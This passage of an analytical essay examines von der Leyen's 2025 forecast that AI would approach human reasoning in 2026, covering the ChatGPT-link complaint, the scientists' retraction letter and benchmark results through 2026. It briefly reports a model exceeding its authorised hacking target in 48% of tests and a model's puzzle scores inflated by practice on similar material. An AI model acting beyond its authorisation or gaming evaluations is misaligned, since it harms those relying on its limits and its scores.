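Only one of the four had named 2026, and he had hedged it. The "scientific literature" that the Commission also invoked would have to be something other than the best-known surveys, whose estimates were two decades later. The Commission had better support for the direction of change, which researchers and executives agreed on, than for the date.

### The ChatGPT link

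One of the links in the Commission's reply led to a second dispute. The ICCL found that it contained a tag of the kind ChatGPT adds to the addresses of web pages it cites, and on 14 November 2025 it announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. These tags let the owners of the pages see where their visitors came from, and they remain in the address when someone copies it.

The ICCL objects on grounds of openness and accuracy. In *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a report by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, ICCL senior fellow Kris Shrishak says public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents and name the tool, even if staff have checked the output. According to L'Indipendente, the ICCL also argues that chatbots are built to be convincing, not necessarily reliable, while EU institutions have a duty to give accurate information.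 The ICCL thinks the Commission may also have broken its own guidelines, which tell staff not to put AI-generated content into official communications.

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that staff had clear guidelines, last updated that May. "We have our own GPT tool," the spokesperson said, and "there is always human oversight." This reply described the general policy but did not explain the link. If anything, it makes the link harder to excuse, because the tag came from OpenAI's product. The Commission had built an in-house alternative, GPT@EC, at an estimated cost of €7 million over three years, according to Shrishak and Birhane.

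The ICCL has a point about openness, but the tag proves little about the reply's accuracy. It shows that someone took an address from a ChatGPT answer at some stage. It doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote any of the reply, which L'Indipendente seems to imply. A link is also one of the easier things to check, because anyone can open it and see whether it leads to the page it is supposed to. Whether a copied address counts as "AI-generated content" under the guidelines is debatable.

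A subtler worry about using a chatbot for this kind of job is that the answer depends on how the question is worded. A chatbot asked who thinks AI will approach human reasoning by 2026 will find people who do, and they will tend to be famous and often quoted. It may leave out a survey pointing to 2047 unless the question calls for it. The list of three well-known chief executives and one well-known professor is consistent with such a search, but also with an official remembering headlines, so it can't show how anyone compiled it.

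The tag has no date either. An official may have looked for support after the ICCL's request arrived, in which case the link played no part in the speech. Or a speechwriter may have found the page that way in the spring and kept the address. The complaint is about how officials answered a request for documents, so even a finding wholly in the ICCL's favour would not show what whoever wrote the speech had read by 20 May.

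## Why did scientists ask her to withdraw the claim, and how did the Commission answer?

On 10 November 2025, almost six months after the speech, the ICCL published an open letter from scientists to von der Leyen. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, they asked her to retract the statement, examine the marketing claims of AI products diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence. By then the ICCL had the Commission's account of its sources, and the signatories criticised those sources as well as the statement. Four days later, the ICCL complained to the Ombudsman about the ChatGPT link.

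### Who signed

The first 73 signatories came from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The letter stayed open for signature, and L'Indipendente counted more than 200 names within four days. CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, reported in *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* that the signatories worked in cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology.

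People began arguing about the scientists' expertise at once. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied on the site frontpage, one commenter listed a professor of English literature, a professor of history and anthropology and an assistant professor of sustainability, but admitted picking them to make a point. Another commenter, Lapra, replied with fifteen different names, including Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij, Ronald de Haan and Abeba Birhane. Most of the fifteen were academics in AI or computational cognitive science.

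The second list is more useful. Whether AI is approaching human reasoning depends on both what human reasoning is and what the machines do, so cognitive scientists deserve a hearing as much as engineers do. But nobody is a proven expert in forecasting AI, and a forecast can be right even if two hundred people sign an objection to it.

### Was the claim false?

*AI a velká očekávání (4)* reproduces the text in which the signatories call von der Leyen's remark an "unscientific and inaccurate statement that AI is nearing human reasoning". The two charges need different evidence. A forecast is unscientific if whoever makes it has no good grounds for it, and the Commission's disclosure had given its critics plenty of material to support that charge. To show in November 2025 that a forecast about 2026 was inaccurate, they needed a reason it couldn't come true.

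According to a summary shared by saubeidl in *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, the scientists objected that her date contradicts a scientific consensus that AI won't match human intelligence before 2050. But in the paragraphs that the Czech blog reproduces, the signatories mention 2050 only when quoting von der Leyen, and they don't mention a consensus or offer a date of their own.

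They would have had trouble defending one. A 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, is better evidence for the sceptics. About three quarters of the 475 people who answered its survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But someone can share that view and still expect AGI before 2050 by another route, or expect AI to approach human reasoning without ever becoming AGI.

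The signatories also fault the chief executives for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof". Forecasts are not usually expected to come with formal proof, but some of the signatories had tried to prove the opposite conclusion. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest, de Haan and colleagues imagine an engineer who has unlimited data about human behaviour and can use any method of machine learning. The engineer must find a program that responds as a person would noticeably more often than chance. They argue that any efficient method guaranteed to find such a program would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. Building human-like AI by learning from data would therefore be impossible in practice.

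Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Loading boxes into as few lorries as possible is also a hard problem in theory, but warehouses manage it because their loads are rarely the worst ones a mathematician could devise. Human behaviour may likewise have structure that makes it easier to learn than the worst case, and real learning systems have built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the forecast was false. Even if the theorem held, the forecast could still be right, because a system can come close to human performance on many kinds of reasoning without being human-like in general.

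Several researchers outside the companies thought in 2025 that human-level AI might be fairly near. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google two years earlier, said in August that he used to expect AGI in 30 to 50 years but now thought five to 20 years was a reasonable bet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and continues to improve.

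METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person about an hour, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A working month of 167 hours is a little over seven doublings from one hour, so if the trend continued, models would reach that length in a little over four years, around the middle of 2029. The researchers warned that real work is messier than their tasks.

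The signatories had a good case for calling the claim "unscientific" but a weak one for calling it "inaccurate". Hinton's range started in 2030 and covered fifteen years. METR's trend was about software and might not continue. These researchers made short timelines respectable, but their work didn't justify von der Leyen in telling an audience to expect any particular milestone in human reasoning "already next year".

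### What an interested source is worth

The scientists describe the statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman as marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology". They add that the three men's claims about AGI and superintelligence are tied to their companies' finances.

This may well be true, but it isn't evidence of when AI will approach human reasoning. A claim from someone with a stake in it may be right and still need independent checking. In *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, the Irish columnist Jason Walsh (2025) writes that what industry figures tell politicians "may be true, it may not", but it is partial. Chief executives also see models before anyone else does, which is a good reason to listen to them but makes their claims harder to check.

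A Hacker News commenter used the same kind of argument against the signatories, dismissing them because two had written a paper about "decolonising" the computational sciences. That paper is no better evidence about AI in 2026 than Huang's Nvidia shares are.

Talk of superintelligence isn't only marketing, either. Less than three weeks before the letter, Hinton and Bengio joined more than 850 public figures in calling for a halt to its development, as Digital Watch reported in *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. They didn't say when it might arrive, but their call suggests they take the possibility seriously. The Decoder saw the statement as a sign of how divided the field had become, with some researchers focused on existential risks and others regarding such warnings as exaggerated or strategic.

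The Commission owed the public quite a lot of checking, both because of the financial interest and because it regulates the companies whose heads it was citing.

### Whom the Commission could have asked

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 left the pace of future progress open, but it included a late note by Bengio about o3, a model OpenAI had announced the previous December. He wrote that o3 did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that on some of them it outperformed many human experts, though not all. OpenAI had reported most of those scores itself, but an outside body, the ARC Prize, had checked the result on abstract reasoning. A speechwriter could have used this note to say that AI already did better than many experts on some tests of reasoning, which would have been true and fairly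 startling without predicting anything.

In 2020, while the EU was still negotiating its current budget, the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, published *AI Watch: Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* by Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo. They rated how close technologies such as machine translation, self-driving cars and virtual assistants were to everyday use, with separate ratings for narrow and broad versions of each job. For example, a virtual assistant that sets timers may be ready for sale while one that can hold any conversation is still a research project. An updated version of these ratings would have been more informative for a budget conference than a single predicted year for "human reasoning".

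Commissioners can get outside advice through the Scientific Advice Mechanism, in which Europe's academies nominate scientists to answer their questions. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* records that Margrethe Vestager, then the Executive Vice-President responsible for digital policy, had used it to ask about AI in research. The scientists delivered their advice in April 2024. According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Artificial intelligence in science*, von der Leyen took up their main proposal, a shared European facility for AI research, in her political guidelines for 2024 to 2029. Von der Leyen therefore knew about the mechanism and had acted on its advice.

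The Mechanism also produces quicker reviews. ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* (2025) describes one on AI in emergencies that came out a month after the open letter. According to the review, AI could improve early warnings and damage assessment but has important limitations in new or morally complex situations. Von der Leyen had used storms and floods as her other example in the budget speech.

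The scientific panel that the AI Act requires did not yet exist in May 2025, so it could not have helped. The European Commission invited independent experts to apply that summer, in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The AI Office was already operating. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds.

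Two sentences in a budget speech did not warrant a review by the academies, but an email to the Joint Research Centre or the AI Office would have been proportionate. The Commission may have sent one, since it told the ICCL that its estimates rested partly on its departments' professional knowledge. If so, it would have done better to show the ICCL what its experts had said than to rely on the names of three chief executives.

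### Credibility, and a second doubtful number

The signatories also argue that repeating the companies' language without verifying it damages Europe's standing as a source of scientific knowledge and feeds a speculative bubble.

The complaint about the bubble is hard to take seriously when applied to this speech. Hardly anyone noticed the sentence at the time, and it is difficult to imagine an investor buying Nvidia shares because of it. A bubble also would not show that the technology was weak. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet still changed most people's working lives.

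The signatories' argument about credibility is stronger, especially where it concerns the Commission's own staff. They say such statements make it harder for officials to assess what AI suppliers tell them, at a time when the Commission must regulate those suppliers and also buys from them. An official who doubts a company's claim that its product reasons like a human analyst is in a weaker position if the company can quote the Commission's President.

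It was also the second time in a few months that a member of the Commission had made a striking but poorly supported claim about AI. On 25 September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Commissioner for research, said in a speech that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. She was about to launch a strategy for AI in science, with nearly €100 million set aside for projects in 2026 and 2027. Science|Business, a research policy news service, traced the number to a probable source, a paper posted in December 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper reported that researchers who used AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

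MIT had disowned that paper in May, four months before the speech. The university said it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, and outside scientists suspected the author had invented them. The materials scientists Science|Business consulted knew of no other study that could have produced the figure. One of them, Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth, said the paper was "likely" Zaharieva's source.

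The Commission didn't deny it, but a spokesperson said that other studies, including a recent contribution in *Nature*, pointed to a similar scale of impact. The *Nature* piece was a feature article that gave no figure for patents and quoted several scientists who were sceptical of large companies' claims about new materials. Zaharieva's number was still on the Commission's website when the story appeared.

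Her mistake was worse than von der Leyen's in one respect, because a search for the paper's title would have exposed it, while nobody could look up what AI would do in 2026. In both cases, when asked for a source, the Commission pointed to something well known that did not contain the claim.

Margraf also said that machine learning had been improving materials science for twenty years and that the progress was real. Zaharieva could have made the same point without giving a figure.

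### Present harms

In its announcement, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, the ICCL added that AI already causes discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harm, and that von der Leyen was promoting hype instead of dealing with these problems. AlgorithmWatch makes the same objection to talk of AGI in general.

A week later, Shrishak and Birhane, who had both signed the letter, tried to quantify the spending and electricity use involved. The Commission had paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and its own chatbot runs on services provided under those contracts. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% in the area around Dublin in 2023. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

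These problems are real, but they weren't caused by the belief that AI will soon reason like a person. Irish data centres were already using that electricity before von der Leyen's speech, much of it for ordinary cloud services. A government that expected no further progress in AI might still want more capacity to run the models it has. To show that the forecast diverted policy, the critics would need to point to a protection the Commission dropped or money it moved because it thought human-level reasoning was near. They don't do so in these pieces, though Shrishak was warning of a risk when he told RTÉ that the Commission "risks proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds and being complicit in AI harms".

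### "Not guessing the future"

In a reply reported by RTÉ, a Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission had forecast human-level AI for 2026. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and not be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier, and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios rather than guessing the future.

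The first part is correct, as far as it goes. Von der Leyen had said "approach human reasoning", a looser and weaker claim than human-level AI. Others had overstated what she said, including in the title of the LessWrong post. Walsh wrote that she had said AI would reach human levels of reasoning, and L'Indipendente translated "approach" with an Italian verb that means "reach". The spokesperson could truthfully deny all of these versions, but the signatories had quoted her words correctly and were asking about those.

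The reply is much less convincing as a defence of what she had actually said. The spokesperson replaced her forecast, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", with a statement about the past, "Progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and presented it as what the Commission had been saying all along. The statement about the past is well supported, since surveyed researchers had brought their own dates forward, but it can be true even if her forecast turns out to be false.

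The last sentence of the reply fits the speech as a whole better than it fits the disputed line. Von der Leyen wanted a budget that could cope with whatever came, and she said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by 2034. But she mentioned only one future for AI in 2026 and said that "we" expected it. Someone preparing for different scenarios would have named at least one other, such as progress slowing down.

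If the spokesperson's version was the Commission's real view, von der Leyen could easily have corrected the claim by saying that some experts expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year or two and others thought it much further off. She had said something close to this in Paris that February. The reply did not withdraw the sentence or promise the independent evidence the scientists had asked for. A week after the letter, Shrishak and Birhane were still calling for a retraction, and there is no sign that one followed.

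## Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year" runs to the end of December 2026. Her wording is too vague to test because it sets no threshold for "approach" or "human reasoning".

On one reading, the Commission's May 2025 prediction had already come true when it was made. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test how well a machine reasons about unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of them in late 2024, and 88% when it could spend an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The average person solved 64% of a similar set, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. But a version of o3 that OpenAI later released solved only 53%, so whether AI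 had overtaken the average person on this test by May 2025 depends on which version is counted.

Judging her claim requires a test. Three seem fair: whether AI matches ordinary people on reasoning puzzles, whether it can solve closed problems (those with a known answer) that take experts weeks, and whether it can do most professional work reliably. Anyone choosing tests in the autumn of 2026 already knows the results and can pick ones that support or undermine her claim, which is a good reason to use more than one.

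### Reasoning puzzles

ARC Prize published a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, eight weeks before the budget speech. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize some coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole.

ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public, who averaged 60%. The later paper by Chollet and colleagues reports 66%, counting every attempt. At least two people solved each puzzle that ARC Prize kept. People who said they were good at mathematics or programming did not do clearly better than the rest, which suggests that the puzzles depend little on specialist knowledge.

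Six days before the speech, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model shared the best score of any AI model, 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise. By this test, AI was far from human reasoning in May 2025.

Sixteen months later, AI was well past the average person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, gives a score of 95.0%. OpenAI ran that test itself, but the figure is believable because another company's model had already come close. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July.

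A machine can get better at puzzles without getting much better at reasoning, just as a child can by doing enough practice papers. ARC Prize's staff believe this has happened to some extent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could cause it, on purpose or not, by having a model invent similar puzzles, checking its solutions, training it on the steps behind the correct ones, and repeating this over millions of puzzles.

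Their evidence comes from the working of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC puzzles use numbers for colours, and the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not given it the code or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had met ARC material in training, but not how much of its score came from practice. They also write that current models "excel at reasoning", so they evidently don't think practice explains everything.

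In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which is harder to prepare for. It consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, has a few moves, and must work out what the moves do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with a typical person who finished the same level. ARC Prize squares the ratio, so a model that takes twice as many moves gets a quarter of the marks. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best human player, then switched to the median player. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this and another small change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

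When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the "Standard" harness, which treats every company's models alike, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions, using features OpenAI had designed.

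For comparisons between models, 62.7% is the right figure. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and many reports compared that with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the settings matter.

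However, the adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize reasonably believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without such help, but von der Leyen didn't forecast AGI. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

Even a score of 62.7% may match or exceed what an ordinary person would get. About ten people tried each game, and typically five or more finished it, so many people did not.

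Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and clear ways to win. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

Practice may also have helped Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

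These are reasons not to call Astra a general reasoner. But if von der Leyen meant that AI would come close to ordinary people at solving unfamiliar puzzles, her prediction came true months before the end of 2026.

### Problems that take experts weeks

Some people use "human reasoning" to mean more than solving puzzles that an untrained person can finish in a few minutes. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder test. It began as 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that they can take experts weeks to solve.

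Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

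The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. In January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grading, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it issued a corrected set of 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Some of the early scores may have been too low, because a correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. But errors on that scale can't explain most of a rise from about 5% to 97.6%.

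OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems that Epoch used for testing, along with their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but training on the answers would be expected to have the opposite effect. Anthropic had no such access, and its model's score is not far below OpenAI's.

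Models do much worse on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five models on 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. This result is poor evidence against von der Leyen's forecast, though, because human mathematicians had solved none of them.

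Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. OpenAI says that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best limit of 240.

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because developers can check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. One person would probably not do as well across so many subjects, but specialists might still do better in their own.

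The forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 came true for hard mathematics, where "approach" now looks too cautious. There is less evidence from other subjects, but it also supports the forecast.

### Most professional work

Most jobs involve problems that have no answer key. An accountant or a planning officer has to work out what the problem is, notice when something has changed and know when to ask. If von der Leyen meant that AI would do this sort of work about as dependably as people, her forecast looks much less accurate.

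The closest measure of progress toward human reasoning is METR's estimate of the longest tasks an AI model can complete half the time. In March 2025, the best model's limit was about an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, and it doesn't seem to have published a figure for Astra.

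AI succeeded half the time on METR tasks that would take a person two working days. Those are long tasks, but that success rate is too low for work such as bookkeeping. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, which are easier to check than a lot of office work.

The trend has nevertheless sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working month of 167 hours in the spring of 2027, about two years sooner than the older seven-month trend implied. That would be soon after von der Leyen's deadline, but AI would still complete tasks of that length only half the time.

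In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work closer to a real job, giving them research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra, but the agents evidently had more trouble with other parts of the research than with writing the code.

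Astra's scores in OpenAI's own table are uneven. It almost completes FrontierMath but scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on the company's internal data-science tasks. It scores 72.6% on operating a computer, but that includes credit for partly finished tasks.

These percentages don't measure what share of a job the model can do. Designers of such tests usually leave out tasks that current models can easily do, and OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. Astra's score on AutomationBench was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, so scores on that test may not stay low for long.

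According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work. A GDPval result would have been more useful because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such work.

A dependable worker also stays within their authority. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and people in most offices would have found even an occasional lapse alarming.

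In her September 2026 address, von der Leyen talked about "creating the value that AI has not yet delivered" and moving it "from the screen to the real economy", Help Net Security reported. She didn't speak as if AI had transformed most work.

By late October, AI had not come close to doing most professional work dependably, and it would be surprising if that changed by the end of December. Her defenders could fairly describe going from one hour to 16 in about a year as "approaching", but on that reading almost any progress would have made the forecast come true.

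### What forecasters expect now

Some forecasts still give the 2050 date that von der Leyen treated as outdated. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by then that AGI exists. Accounting for the other 20% would put the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived somewhat later than 2050.

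The institute's definition is also very demanding. A system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could believe that AI came close to human reasoning in 2026 and still expect it to take another 24 years to meet that standard. So the survey doesn't contradict von der Leyen, though it does show that not all experts had adopted her timetable.

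They may be too cautious. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who put AGI in 2050 partly because they expected AI to struggle with research mathematics for another decade should presumably reconsider, though those who were more worried about reliability have less reason to.

Other forecasts give much earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The four-year gap shows how much the definition of general AI matters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement was about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He runs part of a company that is trying to do this, so he has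 inside knowledge and an interest in being believed.

### Was it a good forecast when she made it?

The forecast came true for puzzles and mathematics, but this doesn't show that the Commission had good reasons for it. The week before the forecast, the best model had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and the sources the Commission named did not support the date well.

In May 2025, there was a decent case that AI had a good chance of matching ordinary people on ARC Prize's puzzles by the end of 2026. o3 had just made a large jump on ARC-AGI-1, and the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every seven months. ARC Prize expected current models to fail its new test, but even it guessed that the strongest version of o3 might score 15 to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The press accounts of the Commission's answer do not mention any such reasoning.

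Amodei, Altman and Bengio said in various ways that the field was moving much faster than surveys of researchers implied, and they were right on the tests where progress is easiest to measure. This doesn't show that AI companies' forecasts are reliable, but it is some evidence for them. Officials who hear similar warnings now should take them more seriously than they had reason to in May 2025, and should still ask for evidence that doesn't come from the companies.

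The scientists who asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim were right that it was poorly founded, but calling it "inaccurate" looks less justified now than it did in November 2025, because AI has passed two of the three tests. El Periódico's *Científicos de todo el mundo acusan a Von der Leyen de exagerar* (2025) went further and found no sign that superintelligence was possible, but von der Leyen had not predicted superintelligence.

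Hardly anyone seems to have revisited the forecast in 2026, although it can now be checked. Von der Leyen could claim some credit for it but doesn't appear to have done so. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that she told the Adopt AI Summit in a video message that Europe's biggest obstacle would be how its societies adapt, not the technology. Someone might say that because they thought machines had already come close to human reasoning, or only because they wanted more factories to use the AI they can already buy.

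## Does the Commission plan and spend as if human-level AI were near?

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a spending plan issued as a communication on 9 April, predicted that the next generation of frontier models would bring a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". It used this prediction to argue for a new class of very large computing centres. In November 2025, however, a Commission spokesperson said that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios, not guessing the future.

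A plan can mention AGI without depending on it. Better evidence of dependence is whether any payment is conditional on AGI arriving, whether the drafters would have budgeted different sums if they had thought AGI merely possible, and whether the spending would serve no purpose if AGI never came.

### The case for gigafactories

By April 2025 the EU had chosen hosts for 13 AI factories, its supercomputing centres for start-ups and researchers. It expected to invest €10 billion in these and related supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. The largest factories would have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. An "AI gigafactory" would have more than 100,000, which the Commission hoped would be enough to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).

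The Commission wanted up to five gigafactories. It planned to raise €20 billion for AI infrastructure through the InvestAI investment scheme. If five gigafactories were built and received all of that money, each would get €4 billion. The EU and its member states would contribute grants and guarantees, and private companies would finance the rest.

The Commission based its argument for these centres partly on AGI. It reasoned that models had progressed in two years from processing text to reasoning and acting on their own, that this progress would continue towards AGI, and that Europe's existing machines were too small for it to lead the next wave. A page later it also gave AGI as one reason to help European AI companies grow with investment funds and public contracts. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, which describes a draft from before publication,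 already links the gigafactories to models "edging towards" AGI.

But before the plan was published, the Commission had already announced the gigafactories in its Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, and von der Leyen had announced the €20 billion in Paris in February. The plan's section on gigafactories contains no calculation showing that AGI requires five sites or €20 billion. A connection is still possible, because the Paris speech also contained the first version of her forecast about human reasoning. The same belief could have influenced both the sum and the plan, though in Paris she reported it only as other people's opinion.

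The Commission also had reasons for gigafactories that would apply to AI well short of AGI. It wanted Europe to compete in science and industry without depending on foreign suppliers, and it pointed to the supply problems of the pandemic. A European company training a large model to design medicines needs processors whether or not AGI is near. The *AI Continent Action Plan*, a summary page on the Commission's website, says simply that the gigafactories' objective is to "train and develop complex AI models".

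The gigafactory plan assumes that advanced AI will keep needing computing on a large scale, not that AGI is near. The Commission acknowledged that better training methods had made models more efficient, but asserted that frontier models would still need vast amounts of computing. The gigafactories would lose much of their purpose if someone learned to train excellent models on a few thousand processors, even if one of those models were AGI. But there would still be plenty of demand for them if AI stopped improving well short of AGI and large models remained useful.

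The timetable also fits poorly with a belief that AGI was imminent. The formal call for gigafactory projects was due in the last quarter of 2025. In the same plan, the Commission wrote that permits for a European data centre often took more than 48 months. At that speed, a company that applied at the end of 2025 might still be waiting at the end of 2029. The Commission proposed to speed up permits, but a drafter who expected the next generation of models to match people should have worried that the gigafactories would come too late to build those models.

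The gigafactories are late. On 30 November 2026, von der Leyen said that 19 AI factories were running and that there would soon be seven gigafactories, and insisted that there could be no more delays, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). The delay is weak evidence about what the Commission believes, since governments are often slow to do things they consider urgent.

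### Apply AI and the next budget

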